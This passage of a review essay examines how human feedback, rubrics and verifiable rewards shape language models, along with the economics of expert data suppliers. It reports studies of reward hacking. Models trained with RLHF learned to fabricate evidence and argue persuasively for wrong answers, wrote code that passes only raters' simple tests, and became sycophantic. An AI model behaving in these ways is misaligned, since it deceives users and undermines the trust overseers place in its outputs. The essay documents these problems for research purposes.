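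These comparisons measured which answer a judge liked better, which depends heavily on style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with correct answers. A handful of examples was enough to fix a model's style, but its scores on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions kept rising with more examples. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly finds that shallow changes to a model were enough to make it safe and inoffensive but left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness.

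Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the length of the shortest program that uses the model's parameters to reach a given score on a task. The program can include a prompt, training examples or parameter changes, all compressed. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires.

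Without adaptation, the three pretrained models the researchers tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Pretraining was essential, since the researchers' best score with a smaller Olmo3 model was 1.1% when its parameters were random and 67.6% after pretraining. They also argue that the 2025 study exaggerated the gap in mathematics because it adapted only the model's output layer, which produces neither short programs nor high scores.

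But post-training also raised the highest score the researchers could reach. Their best mathematics score with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% after pretraining and 82.8% after post-training. Reaching 58.4% required about 6 gigabytes of adaptation. For the post-trained models they tested, programs longer than about a kilobyte made hardly any difference.

These results call for caution, partly because SmolLM3's post-training data included the training problems for this test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues may also have missed shorter programs, and their figures don't isolate the effect of ratings because they cover everything the developers did after pretraining. Still, the hypothesis seems right about where most of the information comes from but wrong that only style changes, because an ability that takes gigabytes of adaptation to reach is of little use to somebody typing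 a question.

### Replacing raters with written principles

If ratings mostly select among things a model can already do, perhaps another model could supply them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels of harm. People wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fit the principles. Anthropic trained the reward model on these choices instead of contractors' choices.

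A 1,000-word list of principles would compress to about 450 bytes at Chinchilla's predicted loss, far less than the ratings for InstructGPT could contain. Such a short list can work because the judge has already learned from human text what words like "harmful" mean. People therefore still contribute by writing the text that the judge learned from, choosing the principles, and possibly rating answers to train the judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that specific principles implicitly reflect some of their designers' preferences. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public help choose the principles. In another, Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts principles from existing human ratings.

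AI labels are much cheaper. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of a course on RLHF, estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI comparison less than one cent. The quality seems to depend on the task:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback for summaries and dialogue, though many systems keep some human supervision.
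- *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) also reports that people had no significant preference between the resulting models on such tasks. But AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct while making them less harmful.
- In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally with an AI's and a person's annotations when they judged them sentence by sentence. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% the person's, perhaps because the AI's were better formatted.

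A mix of human and AI-generated data may need very few human labels. *ALMA* (2024) started with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples, under 1% of the usual amount, and had the model generate the rest of its training data. After 11 rounds, the model came close to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct on several benchmarks, although other models did the scoring. According to Lambert, leading companies still treat their human preference data as an important competitive advantage. Lambert also cites research in which the best results came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the others to AI.

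*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a person's rating as the true value plus random noise that averages to zero, and an AI's rating as the true value plus a fixed bias, such as one toward long answers. In this model, averaging 100 independent human ratings reduces the typical error tenfold, but averaging 100 ratings from the same AI leaves its bias unchanged.

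Human errors don't always average out, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent raters in two datasets were biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make the averages more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

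### When a model exploits its reward model

A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that it scores highly, including those it scores too highly. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the damage using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers fitted a second reward model to the gold model's labels and optimised a language model against the second one. Its gold score rose at first and then fell. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), gives the curve as

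R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gain in true reward, and d is the square root of the average drift from the starting model, measured as in the penalty above. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and falls to zero by the time d reaches 12.2. The 2024 paper finds that the same curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

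*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments didn't yield a clear rule for the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use them to predict how much further a model could improve with ten times more ratings.

The timing of people's ratings also matters. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a program that played to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made rallies very long. Continued ratings can correct such behaviour because raters see what the program is currently doing.

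### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Such behaviour is known as sycophancy, and a common explanation for it is that raters like answers that agree with the user.

Human raters prefer more agreeable answers, but only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's comparisons, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when the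 user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference. If the answers differed only in agreeableness, Anthropic's figures would imply a reward difference of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35, under the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 0.1, full optimisation would multiply the odds of agreement by about 35, raising a model's rate of agreement from 10% to 79%. Real answers differ in many other ways, including accuracy, so the actual effect could be much smaller or reversed.

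Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the language model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When they then sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

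Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of models from pretraining to release. Even the base models shifted towards a wrong answer if the prompt said somebody believed it, and shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. This fits their training, since what a professor says about a subject is usually a good predictor of the text that follows.

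Giving in during a conversation was different. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up over half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu-3 family, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage. So demonstrations can also teach a model to give in, and ratings can partly undo this. Yao and colleagues tested mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and results may differ in longer conversations.

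Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't automatically prevent inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised the model's rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points.

### Answers that persuade without being right

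Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they miss the mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Raters earned more for correct judgements but had only three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes.

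RLHF made people more likely to approve the models' answers but barely made the answers more correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before → after | Rise in wrong answers accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

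Each reading question had only two possible answers, so the raters' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. The models had learned to quote evidence selectively, invent evidence and build consistent arguments for the wrong answer. They learned this without anyone setting out to train them to deceive, because a convincing argument for a wrong answer could earn a high score.

The programming result shows that a model trained against a limited check can learn to pass it without solving the problem. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues mimicked this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset for its problem. After training, the model wrote more incorrect programs that passed the raters' tests, and its code became harder to read. The dataset's full set of tests, about 34 per problem, could catch such errors,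 but people had written those tests too, without the raters' ten-minute limit.

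## Who produces the human input now, and of what kind?

A computer can score a program by running it on inputs for which somebody has worked out the right outputs. Legal briefs and investment memos have no equivalent test, so AI developers now pay professionals to write rubrics, which are scoring checklists of what good work on a particular task contains. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a large supplier of rubrics, and argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that AI laboratories need them more than raw text.

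Earlier paid work was simpler. Mechanical Turk workers accepted or rejected a name for each ImageNet photograph, and OpenAI's contractors wrote and ranked answers. According to Contrary Research, Mercor still sells demonstrations and comparisons, but it also sells rubrics and practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a task many times. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes mathematicians annotating formal proofs, lawyers marking up briefs and professors grading essays.

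Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. Some wrote rubrics, while others graded the rubrics or used them to grade a model's answers. Still others wrote ideal answers and recorded every step they took, so that a model could learn the procedure as well as the result.

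Simple labelling continues alongside all this. Dzieza describes a Mercor project in which about 5,000 people tagged whatever appeared in Instagram videos.

### From a rubric to a reward

Suppose a bakery chain is thinking of buying its flour supplier for $40 million, $30 million of it borrowed at 6% interest. A prompt contains both companies' accounts and asks for a one-page memo to the board. An expert has written ten criteria and given each a weight, and a language model acting as judge has checked two memos against them:

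| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends for or against in the first paragraph | 10 | yes | yes |
| Gives the price as 8 times the supplier's yearly profit | 15 | yes | yes |
| Puts the yearly interest at $1.8 million | 15 | yes | no |
| Warns that the supplier's profit depends on the price of wheat | 15 | no | yes |
| Warns that rival bakeries may stop buying from the supplier | 15 | no | yes |
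| Compares the purchase with a long-term supply contract | 10 | yes | no |
| Says which figures are estimates | 5 | no | yes |
| Uses only figures that follow from the accounts | 10 | yes | yes |
| Fits on one page | 3 | yes | yes |
| Explains its technical terms | 2 | yes | yes |

The reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and sᵢ is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if not. Memo A gets 0.65 and memo B gets 0.75.

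*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) feeds a judge's scores into GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the model wrote two more memos, scoring 0.40 and 0.60, the average would be 0.60. Training would then make memo B more probable, memo A slightly more probable and the worst memo less probable. If all four memos had met every criterion, the model would have learned nothing from the comparison. This helps explain why some developers want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle. Workers call these requests "stumpers", and Dzieza found that people struggled to invent them.

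The expert never reads the memos, so one rubric can be used to score any number of them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model with 4 billion parameters using 402 prompts, a fifth of them held back for validation. Experts had curated about seven yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. The model produced 12,800 answers over 50 training steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers to each prompt. Using a Google model to judge them cost about $12.

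The average score rose from 0.774 on the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 on the third, then declined. When the researchers generated new answers and had an OpenAI model grade them, the result also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive. The gain may therefore partly reflect the first judge's scoring preferences.

A rubric can also omit something important. If the flour supplier faces a ruinous lawsuit and none of the ten criteria mentions it, a memo that overlooks the lawsuit loses no points. A model could also collect the 15 points for wheat prices by adding the same sentence to every memo about a food company. The weights are a matter of judgement too. If the expert had given the interest calculation a weight of 40, memo A would have outscored memo B by 0.72 to 0.60, and the model would have learned to write differently.

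### Building a place to practise

Software developers have already written many of the tests that a coding environment needs. Suppose a calendar program wrongly gave February 2100 a 29th day, and a developer fixed the bug and added a test that checks for 28 days. To turn this into an exercise, an engineer copies the project as it stood before the fix, installs everything it needs to run, and gives the model the original bug report. The model can read and edit files and run the program. It earns a reward of 1 if the new test passes and all the old tests still pass, and 0 otherwise.

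The engineer first checks that the new test fails on the old version and passes with the developer's fix, which shows that the task is possible. The engineer also has to remove the project's later history, or the model could look up the answer. A large project may contain thousands of such fixes, and engineers can automate much of the work of turning them into tasks. The model has no solution to copy, but people wrote the program, the bug report and the test, mostly without intending to train a model.

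Office work seldom comes with tests, so suppliers build more of the environment themselves. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Human Resources Director reports that these include imitations of the messaging program Slack and the sales program Salesforce. In a copy, a model can email the wrong client or delete a record without harming anyone, and an engineer can reset everything for the next attempt. A program can score attempts at some tasks by checking whether the right record changed, but other tasks need a rubric.

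A copy of Slack is of little use without content, so people also have to invent a company that uses it. Dzieza reports that on projects Mercor calls world-building, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of a fictional business, such as a mining company deciding whether to start building data centres. Each team writes a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. A second team then looks for tasks in this world that the model fails, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them.

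### Workers, pay and revenue

Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, but far fewer are working at any one time. Human Resources Director, citing The New York Times, reports that in July 2026 Mercor was paying over 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes an advertisement offering financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds portfolios and plans retirement withdrawals. At those rates, $133 is about 1 to 1.5 hours' pay, so most contractors must either work few hours or earn a lower hourly rate.

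Dzieza describes workers who waited weeks for a project to resume, then raced one another for tasks. Mercor ended an Instagram project that paid $21 an hour and offered the same work under a new name at $16. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that suppliers pay some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour, and a 2026 Advisor Perspectives headline reads *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*

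Mercor's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a year) was $450 million in October 2025, according to Contrary Research. Foody said it passed $2 billion in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that its revenue is gross, so it includes money that goes straight to contractors. At $4 million a day, contractors would receive about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly three-quarters of Mercor's revenue.

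The 2025 figures are less consistent. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that Mercor was paying professionals over $1.5 million a day in November 2025. That is about $550 million a year, more than the company's annualised revenue a month earlier. Either sales jumped within weeks or the two figures count different things. By July 2026, daily pay had grown about 2.7-fold and revenue more than fourfold. The growth in pay may be the better guide to the growth in human work.

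Figures for other suppliers are patchier:

- Handshake, a recruiting company that moved into training data, began 2026 with annualised revenue of $550 million and had passed $1 billion by April, according to figures from the company that Human Resources Director reports. Some of that may still come from recruiting.
- Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI in 2025, partly to hire its chief executive. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available.
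- Advisor Perspectives gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing. These reflect what investors expect the companies to earn, so they are a poor measure of how much data anyone has bought.

By mid-2026, Mercor and Handshake together had annualized sales of over $3 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computation for research and training.

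Some of the money buys less human judgement than it seems to. One retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor had cut the target time for each task from eight hours to three and a half. The expert then began asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for questions that a model couldn't answer, and used another chatbot to make them sound human. Suppliers forbid this, but they can't always detect it. Raters whom Google hired through a contractor faced similar pressure, according to Human Resources Director. One rater's time to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words was cut from 30 minutes to 15. Wen and colleagues also gave their raters strict time limits, and those raters often approved wrong answers.

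Contractors also sometimes sell knowledge that belongs to a former employer. Some of Mercor's contractors used to work at Goldman Sachs or McKinsey, and Slashdot reports that Foody has acknowledged a risk to trade secrets. A former banker's rubric for a memo may contain standards that a bank developed over decades.

### Would the abilities exist without the purchases?

AI developers keep buying expert work, so they evidently expect it to help with tasks that no program can score. The work doesn't have to help much to be worth its price. For a developer that spends $4.1 billion on computation, 2.5% more computation would cost about $103 million, so spending $100 million on rubrics would be a better purchase if the rubrics improved its models as much. Developers also use some of the expert work to test finished models, which may guide their decisions but doesn't train the models directly.

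The price of human input also doesn't show whether a cheaper source would have worked. People could charge for filling in multiplication sheets that a calculator could complete just as well. For rubrics, the substitute might be another language model. *Rubrics as Rewards* used synthetic rubrics for its medicine and science training sets instead of commissioning each one from a professional. If synthetic rubrics work as well as purchased ones, hiring professionals adds little, although the model that wrote the synthetic rubrics still learned from human text.

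Workers' accounts are hard to interpret for the same reason. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who corrected a model's Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor, found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week, according to Human Resources Director. A linguist told Dzieza that questions the models failed had become so hard to find that output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. The models may have improved by learning from these workers or for other reasons, such as better pretraining or search tools. To find out, a developer could train the same model three times with equal computation, once with the purchased rubrics, once with synthetic ones and once with neither.

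### The suppliers' case for lasting demand

Silver and Sutton expect machines to learn mostly from their own experience. In a reply to their essay, Scale AI, which sells human data, accepts that models will learn by acting and observing the results, but argues that this changes the form of human data instead of ending the need for it. Signals of success in the real world can be rare, late or hard to interpret, especially in professional work, so people will have to build environments and ways of measuring success, it says. Foody goes further and argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable.

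Scale AI and Mercor both sell what they predict the world will need. Scale AI calls itself uniquely positioned to build the environments, and Foody made the argument while announcing a $750 million investment in Mercor. Human Resources Director observes that suppliers need models to improve enough to show that the data is valuable, but to remain imperfect enough that customers keep buying it. Some of the workers expect to run out of skills they can sell.

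Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* offers some evidence that much remains to be done. The 29 benchmarks in its index cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American occupations, or about 5%. But the index leaves out private benchmarks and those that models have largely solved, and a model may be able to do a task that no benchmark covers. The count is therefore a better measure of the shortage of public tests than of what models can't do. Mercor has a commercial interest in that shortage because it sells a way to address it.

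Scale AI and Silver and Sutton could both be right, because a system may stop copying human examples and still practise in environments that people built. How much the builders must keep adding depends on the kind of knowledge the system needs. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it. A model might learn the first through practice, but the second often depends on the company's own choices. For example, if a shop lets its staff refund up to $500 without asking a manager, a model couldn't learn that limit by practising in a generic copy of the shop's software. It could learn it from a page in the staff handbook, which the shop's employees have probably already written.

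## Does training against automatic checkers create abilities or bring out existing ones?

A program can compare a model's answer with an answer key, or run its code against tests, without anyone reading the work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to train language models. The checking program, called a verifier, replaces the reward model used in RLHF and typically gives a correct answer 1 and any other answer 0. This training makes language models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or elicits existing ones, meaning that the models learn to use abilities they already had more reliably.

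### How a score of 0 or 1 changes a model

Many RLVR systems use GRPO, the same algorithm that can train models on rubric scores. For a group of G answers with scores r₁ to r_G, it calculates an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The sign of the advantage determines whether an answer becomes more or less probable, and its size determines the strength of the push. For a group of 16:

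| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |

A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced. But if all 16 answers fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This holds even if one of the answers was nearly right. A group of 16 correct answers also contributes nothing to that part.

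If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With 16 answers, that is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. The model therefore learns least from the problems it almost never solves.

The model may still learn to solve such a problem. It uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on easier ones may raise p on a harder one until some attempts succeed. But somebody has to supply problems at the right level, or the model has to start with more skill. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to predict the result of applying four functions in a row to a piece of text. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%, even after 80 million tokens. When supervised training on combined functions came first, accuracy reached about 40%, and reinforcement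 learning then raised it to about 50% with half the tokens.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what people gave it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They used a template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model kept to the format, so the model could use any kind of reasoning.

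During training, the model's share of correct attempts on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers brought the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to reason at greater length, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often.

Nobody wrote model solutions for this phase, but people had supplied most of the problems and a way to check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same work, lists the reasoning problems:

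| Subject | Problems | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final answer matches the reference answer |
| Programming | at least 17,000 | The code passes tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The model picks the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | The answer matches, as in mathematics or science |

Many of the problems came from exams, programming competitions and reports of real software bugs, though a program generated some of the logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

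These answers carry little information. Each science question had at most eight options, so its answer carries at most three bits, or about 8 kilobytes for all 22,000. The base model had 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have learned from those models indirectly.

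DeepSeek's team credits hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation for the result, and says large-scale human annotation wasn't the key. It also says pretraining enabled the model to "generate plausible solution candidates", which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. This explanation is close to the view that training brings out existing abilities.

Adding human-style demonstrations lowered scores at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a more readable model, DeepSeek-R1, the team had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, used a language model to produce more in the same style, and trained the base model on thousands of the results. This version scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%. The team attributes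 the initial drop to the small number of examples.

### Counting more than one attempt

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show whether R1-Zero could solve more problems than its base model. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would solve 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and training would mainly have made its successes more frequent. But if it always solved the same 15.6% of the problems and never solved the rest, training must have enabled it to solve new ones.

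Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to distinguish creating abilities from bringing out existing ones. If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@32 falls from 97% to 50%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, think this kind of polarisation explains why pass@k has fallen in some experiments.

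### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for elicitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models on GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested models on programming, with LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and on mathematics problems with images, with MathVista and MathVision. The starting models for the programming and image tasks had already had some fine-tuning.

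The RLVR models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The programming and image results followed a similar pattern. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Even RLVR models that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

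More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, because the mathematics verifier looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They counted the problems with at least one valid line of reasoning:

| Problems | Starting model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
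| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the base models' lead. It is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

The RLVR models solved almost no AIME problems that the base models had missed. The base model also gave a high probability to their solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Changing the training method made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 over 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The base model still solved more problems at large k when they generated four times as many answers per problem during training and, separately, when they made the trained model's output more random during testing.

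By contrast, distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helped at both small and large k. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model across that range. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR methods don't. But DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through reinforcement learning, and its base model was far larger than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison shows that a small model can learn from a stronger one, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek-R1's skill came from pretraining.

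Valid written reasoning also doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. After RLVR, the reasoning had less effect on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks. Where the reasoning had little effect, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. But on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably came to have more effect on the answer.

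### When random rewards help

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model how to solve the problems.

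*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the Qwen model's gains from random rewards and also got gains by rewarding wrong answers. These gains largely disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, and neither kind of reward helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the experiments that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse.

Researchers have several explanations:

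- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that Qwen3-8B also improves with incorrect rewards, and argues that the training activates memorised answers.
- The starting score may have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat format, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the prompt.
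- The algorithm may strengthen existing habits. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. One account holds that this limit, called clipping, favours the code-like reasoning that Qwen models already tend to use. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Its authors think that their training data didn't overlap with Qwen's.

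*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules. *Probe with Participation Trophies* adds evidence that the model's state before this training affects the result. It trained two versions of OLMo-2, taken from different points in the model's original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the results differed.

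These results weaken many claims that RLVR creates abilities, because a gain on an old benchmark may come from memory or formatting. Models may still learn something from correct rewards, but to test whether they do, researchers need tasks that the model can't have memorised.

### Building skills from simpler ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented such a task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it, and gave each an uninformative name like func_16. A model first learned what each function did, then had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another, without seeing the definitions.

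Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. When the training included combinations of two functions, the model learned to combine functions it had never seen together. It also did better on chains longer than any in its training. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, as long as the model had already learned the puzzle's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

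A blog post about the work, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that in pass@k tests with one function, and to a lesser extent with two, extra attempts closed the gap between the models before and after reinforcement learning. With three or more functions, a large gap remained even at high k. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested tasks that base models could already solve given enough attempts.

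*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reached a similar result with a model pretrained on chains of rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped a model solve larger Countdown puzzles and build expressions with structures it hadn't seen in training, though it still struggled with some lopsided ones.

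Other experiments were less successful. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. When a problem required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on algebra problems that chain several parts together. When supervised training had included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning didn't help, although the model could do each part.

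The zero-signal argument may explain part of this disagreement. A model that occasionally combines two functions correctly can learn from the resulting rewards to do so more often, whereas one that never does gets no reward to learn from.

### Controlling what the model learned first

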